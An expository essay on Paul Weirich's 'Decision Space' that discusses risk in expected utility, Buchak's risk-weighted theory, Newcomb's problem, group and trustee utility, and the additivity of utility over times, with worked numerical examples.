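Outcomes that include risk also conflict with Savage's constant acts, which yield the same consequence in every state. If one consequence is "gaining $3,000 after running a risk", some constant act must yield it. But someone who is certain to gain $3,000 runs no risk over the money, so the act can't yield the consequence as described.

Including risk in consequences also limits the sure-thing principle, which compares acts that have the same consequence in some state. If a consequence includes the risk of the act that produced it, two acts with different risks never have the same consequence. The principle then does not apply to the Allais preferences, so they do not violate it. This preserves Savage's axiom, but the axiom no longer covers most of the comparisons that made it informative.

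Weirich can accept this because he does not define utility by Savage's theorem. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he uses such theorems only to show that utilities are measurable when preferences meet the axioms. Savage's theorem cannot show even this for outcomes that include risk, so Weirich needs another way to measure their utilities.

### Buchak's alternative

Buchak changes the formula and leaves the outcomes alone. In her theory, people have an attitude to risk in addition to their beliefs and desires, and a function *r* represents it. For a gamble with two possible results, where *p* is the probability of the better one, the risk-weighted expected utility is

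REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is lower than p, the agent gives the better result a weight lower than its probability. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that, with more than two results, a result's weight depends on its own probability and on the probability of getting something strictly better. Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak considers maximizing expected utility sufficient for rational preference.

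Her theory can fit the Allais preferences using money alone, but not with every risk function. Her usual example, r(p) = p², fits the version with a sure $2,400 if the utilities are suitable, but it cannot fit the version in *Decision Space*. With u($0) = 0, that version requires both u₃ > 0.64u₄ and 0.04u₄ > 0.0625u₃, and the second inequality implies 0.64u₄ > u₃, which contradicts the first. The function r(p) = p/(2 − p) fits both preferences. With the same utilities for money as before, the 4/5 chance of $4,000 is worth 2.6, less than the sure 3, while the 1/5 chance of $4,000 is worth about 0.433, more than the 0.429 for the 1/4 chance of $3,000.

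Buchak objects that putting the act into the outcome confuses means with ends. She understands decision theory as evaluating means by the ends they may achieve, so she thinks only ends should have utilities. Pettigrew replies that people reasonably care about how results come about. In a case he takes from Bernard Williams, someone must either shoot one prisoner or let a firing squad kill a larger group that includes the same prisoner. It isn't irrational for that person to think the prisoner's death worse if they cause it than if the squad does. Weirich could answer similarly, since he counts an option among its own consequences and an agent may want to avoid risk for its own sake.

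Pettigrew tries to avoid proliferation by calculating the utility of each outcome-act pair from Buchak's risk function. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, accepts that his method is consistent but finds its utilities hard to interpret. In one example, a gamble has results worth 3, 5, 5 and 6, and the method gives them new utilities of 5.1, 5.5, 5.5 and 2.4 for an agent with r(p) = p². The best result now has the lowest utility. Subtracting 3 from each original value should change nothing, but the new utilities become 0, 2.2, 2.2 and 1.2, so the worst result now ranks below the best instead of above it. Buchak concludes that the new utilities conflate two separate attitudes.

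This criticism does not affect Weirich's calculation. His scale has a fixed zero, and subtracting the same amount for risk from every outcome of an option leaves those outcomes in their original order. His view does face the other half of Buchak's dilemma, that too much is left open without such constraints. He relies on the agent's actual desires to settle what is left open.

In *Risk writ large*, Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg (2017) question whether Buchak can treat sums of money as the outcomes in the Allais problem. "$0" and "$3,000" are not final results, because the agent's life continues and may go well or badly either way. Thoma and Weisberg replace the sums with complete outcomes. On one natural way of doing this, Buchak's model implies a preference for risk in the Allais gambles instead of an aversion to it.

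Weirich's more general reason for keeping the formula is that anyone who leaves risk out of outcomes will need one extra rule for risk, another for regret, and so on, and these rules may conflict. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, for example, proposed a new rule for cases like the following. One urn holds 50 red and 50 green balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Most people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. If only money matters, no probabilities explain this preference, since red and green cannot both have a probability below one half in the unknown urn. Gärdenfors and Sahlin discard unreliable probability assignments and choose the option whose lowest expected utility under the remaining ones is greatest. Weirich instead says that betting with less information is riskier, and that this risk lowers the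 utility of both winning and losing. Suppose the prize has a utility of 1, and the risk lowers the utility of either outcome by 0.05 with the known urn and 0.1 with the unknown one. The bets then have expected utilities of 0.45 and 0.40, whichever colour wins.

### Risk as an object of desire

Stefánsson and Bradley agree with Weirich that attitudes to risk are desires. They criticize Buchak's risk function for suggesting that these attitudes are wholly distinct from what people want. In their theory, people have desires about objective chances as well as goods, and the desirability of a chance need not be proportional to its size. They extend a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which lets them measure utility without assuming anything about preferences for risk, so their work could replace Savage's method.

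Objective chance differs from Weirich's epistemic risk. Stefánsson and Bradley compare a coin known to be fair with a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails. An agent may think heads equally likely on both, but the chance of heads is one half for the fair coin and either zero or one for the trick coin. Suppose she values a half chance of $10 at 0.6, where no chance is worth 0 and certainty is worth 1. A bet that pays $10 on heads is then worth 0.6 with the fair coin and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 with the trick coin. For Weirich, both bets are risky because she does not know how either will turn out, and the bet on the trick coin may be riskier because she has less information about that coin.

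In *Rational Responses to Risks* (2020), Weirich says more about which attitudes are rational. He distinguishes a chance of a bad event from an act's risk in relation to all its possible outcomes, and argues that different principles of rationality govern our attitudes to each. The chapter *Evaluation of an Act* also states a "mean-risk principle", on which an act's utility equals its expected utility ignoring its risk, plus the intrinsic utility of the risk. For the 4/5 gamble, this is 3.12 − 0.3 = 2.82, the same total as before, because subtracting 0.3 from every outcome's utility lowers the average by 0.3.

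Weirich justifies the addition by claiming that an agent can evaluate an act's risk and its prospects each in isolation. This resembles his argument that the weights of basic attitudes add, and it has trouble with the same kind of case. Someone might dislike a risk less when the prize is worth having. Weirich could answer that an intrinsic evaluation of the risk leaves out the prize, but this person may have no separate attitude to the risk for that evaluation to measure.

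Nissan-Rozen (2021) reviewed Weirich's *Rational Responses to Risk*, citing both Buchak and Stefánsson and Bradley. Nissan-Rozen and a co-author have also used Stefánsson and Bradley's approach to divide the value of a risky prospect into an instrumental part and an intrinsic part. Both parts are expectations, so a prospect's intrinsic value can vary with the outcome. Weirich's principle, by contrast, assigns a single intrinsic utility to the act's risk.

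### States that depend on the choice

So far, the agent's choice has not affected how likely the states are. Weirich's encyclopedia entry describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. Suppose passing has a utility of 10 and studying reduces utility by 2. Not studying is better by 2 in both states. But if studying raises the probability of passing from 0.5 to 0.9, its expected utility is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, compared with 0.5 × 10 = 5 for not studying.

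The student needs the probability of a state if he takes an option. This could be the probability of the state given the evidence that the option provides, or it could reflect only what the option would cause. The two differ in Newcomb's problem, where an agent can take only an opaque box or also take a transparent box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already predicted her choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the prediction was that she would take only that box, and nothing if it was that she would take both.

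Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time and utility is measured in thousands of dollars. With evidential probabilities, taking one box is worth 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 and taking both is worth 0.1 × 1,001 + 0.9 × 1 = 101. The causal probability of each prediction is the same whichever option she chooses, because her choice cannot change the prediction. If *q* is the probability that the predictor foresaw one box, taking one box is worth 1,000*q* and taking both is worth 1,000*q* + 1, which is higher whatever *q* is.

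Weirich uses causal probabilities. His entry gives two formulas in connection with *Decision Space*. If the states are independent of the option A, its expected utility is

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ) × U(A given Sᵢ).

For any division into states, it is

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ if A) × U(A given (Sᵢ if A)).

The last factor is the utility of the outcome if the agent took A, given that Sᵢ would obtain if she did.

The general formula gives the same answer however one divides the states. In Newcomb's problem, the states could be "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". If the agent takes both boxes, the prediction is right with probability 1 − *q*, so the option is worth (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 1,001 = 1,000*q* + 1, as before. Someone who instead gave "right" a probability of 0.9 for both options would calculate a value of 900 for one box and 101 for two. The principle of pros and cons requires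 this consistency, because listing the same considerations differently should not change their total.

Weirich writes "A given S" instead of "A and S" because people suppose an option and a state in different ways. For example, someone considering a bet that Jefferson City is the capital of Missouri evaluates losing by supposing that St. Louis is in fact the capital, and then asking what would happen if she made the bet. She does not imagine a different history in which Missouri moved its capital. Supposing "A and S" as a single proposition would not let her treat the two parts differently.

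Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrational choices. In his entry, Weirich adds that these theorists can still recommend cultivating, before the prediction, a disposition to take one box, since the disposition would influence the predictor. Some evidential theorists, including Ellery Eells, argue that their own theory also recommends taking both boxes, because an agent who already knows the beliefs and desires that led to the prediction gets no further evidence about it from her choice. Critics reply that some agents lack this self-knowledge, and that a theory of rational choice should apply to them as well.

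## Whether the breakdowns agree, and how the book was received

An option has only one comprehensive utility for an agent, so every correct way of calculating it must give the same number. In the book's fifth chapter, *Two-Dimensional Utility Analysis*, Weirich (2001) combines the two methods described so far. He divides an option's utility among the possible worlds it may bring about and then divides each world's utility among the basic attitudes it realizes.

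### One total, two orders of addition

A world's comprehensive utility equals its intrinsic utility, so the utility of an option *o* is

U(o) = Σᵢ P(wᵢ if o) × IU(wᵢ).

Each IU(wᵢ) is itself a sum over basic attitudes. Let rᵢⱼ be 1 if world wᵢ realizes attitude aⱼ and 0 if it does not. Then

U(o) = Σᵢ P(wᵢ if o) × Σⱼ rᵢⱼ × IU(aⱼ) = Σⱼ IU(aⱼ) × Σᵢ rᵢⱼ × P(wᵢ if o).

The last inner sum adds up the probabilities of all the worlds that realize aⱼ, which gives the probability that the option realizes aⱼ. Therefore

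U(o) = Σⱼ P(aⱼ if o) × IU(aⱼ).

Suppose someone is deciding whether to enter a fitness contest with a cash prize. She has basic desires for health, worth 4, and for money, worth 2, and a basic aversion to effort, worth −1. (Few people want money for its own sake, but it keeps the example simple.) By worlds, the calculation is:

| World | Probability | Intrinsic utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
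| Health with effort | 0.5 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1.5 |
| Money with effort | 0.3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.3 |
| Effort alone | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | 1.6 |

By attitudes, it is:

| Attitude | Probability | Intrinsic utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Money | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Effort | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | | 1.6 |

An aversion to the contest's risk works like the aversion to effort, because the risk is present in every world in which she enters. If this aversion contributes −0.2, both totals fall to 1.4.

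The calculation by attitudes ignores which attitudes are realized together. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of both health and money or neither, and another gives an even chance of health alone or money alone. If health is worth 4 and money 2, both gambles are worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, because each desire has a 0.5 probability of being realized in either gamble. Many people would prefer the second gamble, which cannot leave them with nothing, and decision analysts use pairs like this to test whether utilities add. Weirich can explain the preference by aversion to risk, which may lower the first gamble's utility more because it leads to worlds worth 6 or 0, while the second leads to worlds worth 4 or 2. But this explanation does not fit someone who prefers the second gamble because money matters less to her when she is healthy. Her desire for money does not contribute a fixed amount,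 so the additive formula does not describe her.

### Coarser divisions of states

The agent can merge the first two worlds into a single state, "the contest brings health or money", with a probability of 0.8. If she enters and this state obtains, the outcome's utility is (0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1) / 0.8 = 2.25. The contest is then worth 0.8 × 2.25 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.6, as before.

The merged state's utility depends on the option. Suppose a second contest gives a 0.3 chance of health and a 0.5 chance of money. The merged state still has a probability of 0.8, but its utility is now (0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.8 = 1.75, and the contest is worth 1.2. An analyst who used 2.25 for both contests would wrongly rank them as equal. A forum post, *Decision theory and partition dependence*, describes a similar fault in a naive causal formula, where dividing the states differently can even reverse the ranking of the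 options. Jeffrey's theory avoids the fault with an axiom. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains that this axiom makes an act's utility equal its evidential expected utility. Weirich's general formula avoids the fault by evaluating each outcome given both the option and the state.

Risk makes merging harder. If the aversion to the contest's risk is worth −0.2, the merged state is worth 2.25 − 0.2 = 2.05, and the total is 0.8 × 2.05 + 0.2 × (−1.2) = 1.4. But an agent might treat the merged state as a separate gamble between health and money, which seems safer than the contest because it cannot end in effort alone. If she therefore deducted only 0.1 from that state, her total would be 1.48. To get the right total, she must deduct the risk of the whole option from every part of it.

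### The two arguments in the appendix

In the book's appendix, *Consistency of Calculations of Utilities*, Weirich (2001) gives two reasons to think that his methods agree. First, he has already argued that each method is correct, deriving them all from the principle of pros and cons, and correct methods cannot contradict each other. Second, he verifies their consistency independently, to check that he has applied the principle properly. The appendix answers a representative sample of questions about consistency and leaves others to the reader as exercises.

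The argument from a common derivation is only as strong as the case for each method. The principle of pros and cons does not by itself establish that basic attitudes make fixed contributions or that chances are weighted by their probabilities, so someone who doubts either claim has no reason yet to expect the methods to agree.

An independent check, such as the exchange of sums above, does not rely on the principle. It needs four assumptions:

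- A world's comprehensive utility equals its intrinsic utility.
- Each basic attitude contributes the same amount to every world that realizes it.
- The probabilities of the attitudes come from the probabilities of the worlds.
- Each world's weight is its probability.

Buchak rejects the last assumption, and under her theory the breakdowns no longer agree. With r(p) = p², evaluating the contest by its worlds gives −1 + 0.8² × 2 + 0.5² × 2 = 0.78. Applying the same function to each attitude separately gives 0.5² × 4 + 0.3² × 2 − 1 = 0.18.

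Infinitely many worlds can also cause trouble. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes *n* tosses, the resulting world realizes a desire worth 2ⁿ and an aversion worth −2ⁿ, and no other world realizes either. Every world is worth 0, so the option is worth 0 when evaluated by worlds. When it is evaluated by attitudes, each desire contributes 1 and each aversion −1, and the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … has no sum. Exchanging the order of summation is safe when the number of worlds and attitudes is finite.

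The two calculations can also agree and both be wrong. If the agent in the contest really wants health with a strength of 5, both give 1.6 instead of 2.1. An actual person who estimates the probabilities of worlds and of attitudes separately may get two different totals. She can then tell from the formulas that she has made a mistake, but not where.

### Adding people

Weirich distinguishes consistency from what he calls compatibility, which is whether a method designed for one type of utility also works for another. His example is whether an option's utility for a group, if defined by its utility for the members, also equals the probability-weighted average of the group utilities of its possible outcomes.

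Weirich (2001), in *Group Utility Analysis*, the sixth chapter, returns to the workplace safety standard. Some people may benefit because injuries fall, while others gain nothing personally but share the cost. Weirich argues "in a utilitarian vein" that the standard's group utility is the sum of its utilities for the members, once those utilities are on a common scale:

U(o for the group) = Σₖ Uₖ(o).

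Suppose the group consists of one machine operator and three office workers. Everyone loses 1. The operator also gains 10 if injuries fall, which has a probability of 0.6.

| | Injuries fall (0.6) | Injuries do not fall (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 10 − 1 = 9 | −1 | 5 |
| Each office worker | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Group | 6 | −4 | 2 |

Adding the members' expected utilities gives 5 − 3 = 2, and averaging the group's utilities gives 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−4) = 2. The entry "10 − 1" also breaks the operator's utility down by goals, so the table uses all three of the book's dimensions.

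The two calculations can diverge unless everyone assigns the same probabilities. Suppose the operator thinks injuries will fall with a probability of 0.6, but the office workers think the probability is 0.2. The office workers lose 1 either way, so the members' utilities still add up to 2, which supports adopting the standard. If an analyst instead averages the four people's probabilities, the result is 0.3, and the standard's expected group utility becomes 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × (−4) = −1, which counts against adopting it.

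The sum also requires a common unit. If we double all the numbers for the office workers, none of their preferences change, but the group's total falls from 2 to 5 − 6 = −1. Moving a person's zero point adds the same amount to every option, so it cannot change the group's ranking as long as the options affect the same people. Weirich holds that degrees of desire are real, so there can be a fact about whether the operator's desire for safety is stronger than an office worker's aversion to the cost, but this gives an analyst no way to discover that fact. Schwarz, in *Harsanyi's trick*, explains the economist John Harsanyi's well-known 1955 argument for adding utilities, which derives the sum from a few seemingly harmless assumptions. Roughly, if society and its members all maximize expected utility with the same probabilities, and society is indifferent whenever every member is, then social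 utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem leaves the weights open, and choosing them is the same problem as choosing a common unit.

More recent work derives sums across both people and states from weaker conditions. Mongin and Pivato (2015) study a social observer who ranks prospects that allocate money or utility across individuals and states. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, use statewise dominance, which is roughly the condition that an option at least as good for society in every state is at least as good overall. Together with their other axioms, this implies that society maximizes expected utility. These theorems give a double sum without starting from the principle of pros and cons, so someone who rejects the double sum must reject one of the axioms.

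Egalitarians have a reason to reject the sum as a measure of group utility. A plan that gave each of the four people 0.5 would also have a group utility of 2, so it would rank equal to the safety standard, which benefits one person at the expense of three. The members' desires for equality can count toward the sum, but inequality doesn't otherwise affect it.

Caring about others also raises a question about double counting. If the operator's sister works in the office and wants him to stay healthy for his own sake, his health enters the group total twice, through his desire and through hers. A theory that adds up desires can count both because they belong to different people, but one that adds up how well each person's life goes would probably count his health only once.

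### Deciding for someone who knows less

The seventh chapter, *Application to Trustee Decisions* (Weirich, 2001), applies these methods to decisions that one person makes for another, whom Weirich calls the client. A trustee, such as a financial adviser, typically tries to decide as the client would if the client had the trustee's information. Weirich sets aside cases in which the decision maker overrides the other person's goals, as when a parent sends a musical child to a suitable school although the child would rather go where his friends go.

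Weirich (1988), in *Trustee decisions in investment and finance*, identifies a problem with the obvious method of combining the trustee's probabilities with the client's utilities. The client's utilities for the outcomes include an assessment of risk that rests on the client's own uninformed probabilities.

Suppose a client is considering a fund that will bring either a gain with utility 4 or a loss with utility −2, not counting her aversion to risk. She thinks the probability of a loss is 0.5, but her adviser knows it is 0.1. Her aversion to a risk equals half the standard deviation of these utilities. With her probabilities, the standard deviation is 3, so she deducts 1.5 from each outcome's utility. With the adviser's probabilities, it is 1.8, so she would deduct only 0.9.

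| Method | Calculation | Utility of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Client's probabilities and risk | 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × (−3.5) | −0.5 |
| Adviser's probabilities, client's risk | 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × (−3.5) | 1.9 |
| Adviser's probabilities and risk | 0.9 × 3.1 + 0.1 × (−2.9) | 2.5 |

If a safe bond is worth 2.2 to the client, the mixed method recommends the bond, but she would choose the fund if she were fully informed. Weirich solves this by rebuilding the client's utilities from two components. Acting for the client, the trustee supplies the component due to risk, and the client supplies the rest. Expected utility analysis alone cannot do this, because it takes each outcome's utility as a single number. The trustee must also split that number into parts according to goals to replace the part that concerns risk.

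Weirich presents this as evidence for his "contextualist" approach, which allows a theory to use concepts such as degree of desire without defining them by a measuring procedure, as his "operationist" rivals demand. An operationist who derives utilities only from the client's choices gets a number that already mixes the client's view of the risk with everything else. The example shows why separating the two would be useful. However, the adviser must still find out how the client would feel about a risk she has misjudged, and the simple rule about standard deviations avoids that difficulty only by assumption. The client may also keep worrying about the fund if she never learns what the adviser knows, and that worry is a real harm to her, although a fully informed client would not suffer it.

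The method extends to an expert who decides for a group, such as an official setting the safety standard. If the official applies the same expert probabilities to everyone, the conflict between the two calculations of group utility disappears. The official still needs to know each member's attitude to risk and needs a common unit for measuring their desires.

### Adding times

The chapter on groups in *Decision Space* names three dimensions (people, goals and possible outcomes). The book does not treat time as a further dimension, and none of the chapter titles that a bookseller lists for it concerns time. Weirich divides utility by times in *Models of Decision-Making* (2015), whose index lists time as a dimension and has entries for the additivity of "temporal utility" and for utility during a lifetime. He wrote parts of that book in 2012 at the Center for Philosophy of Science in Pittsburgh,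 whose *Paul Weirich* page describes his project there as simplifying choices, for example by "putting aside the past to focus on the future".

A life's utility is the sum of the utilities of its periods if each realization of a basic attitude belongs to exactly one period and contributes the same amount whatever happens in the other periods. The sum over periods is then the sum over attitudes with the terms grouped by date. In *Aggregating utility across time*, Schwarz gives the example of a chess player who wants to win but also enjoys some moves more than others. If a novel position in move 23 is worth 1, surprising the opponent in move 38 is worth 2, and winning is worth 10, the game is worth 13.

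Some desires concern more than one period. Suppose one life has three periods worth 2, 4 and 6, and another has the same periods in reverse order. Both add up to 12, yet many people would rather have the life that improves. If someone has a basic desire for improvement, worth 1, the first life should be worth 13, but no single period contains the improvement. A convention could assign it to the last period, which would then be worth 7. The index of *Models of Decision-Making* refers to conventions about when an attitude is realized. With the improvement assigned this way, the periods would add up to 13, but the last period's utility would depend on the earlier ones. An agent could no longer evaluate each period separately, which was much of the attraction of dividing a life by times.

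The sum is most useful for ignoring the past. Suppose a writer has spent three years on a novel, and that effort counts as −6 in her life total. Her future would be worth 3 if she finished the novel and 4 if she abandoned it. Both life totals include the −6, so they differ by the same amount as her futures, and she should abandon it. If she also has a basic desire, worth 2, that her effort should result in a book, finishing is worth 5 and she should continue. Her past then matters because she can still satisfy a desire about it, but she can leave out the −6 in both cases.

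### Reviews and later use

The philosopher James Joyce, who also works on causal decision theory, reviewed *Decision Space* in the journal *Ethics* in 2003. The journal *Philosophy of Science* also published a review, titled *Paul Weirich, Decision Space*, which went online in 2022.

According to the publisher's page, 31 works cite Weirich's book, but the count does not separate those that use the method from those that only mention it. The clearest later uses of the method are Weirich's own. Besides adding times, he worked in Pittsburgh on a model for government regulation of risks such as those of genetic therapy. Like his account of trustees, the model assumes one can separate a risk from other considerations.
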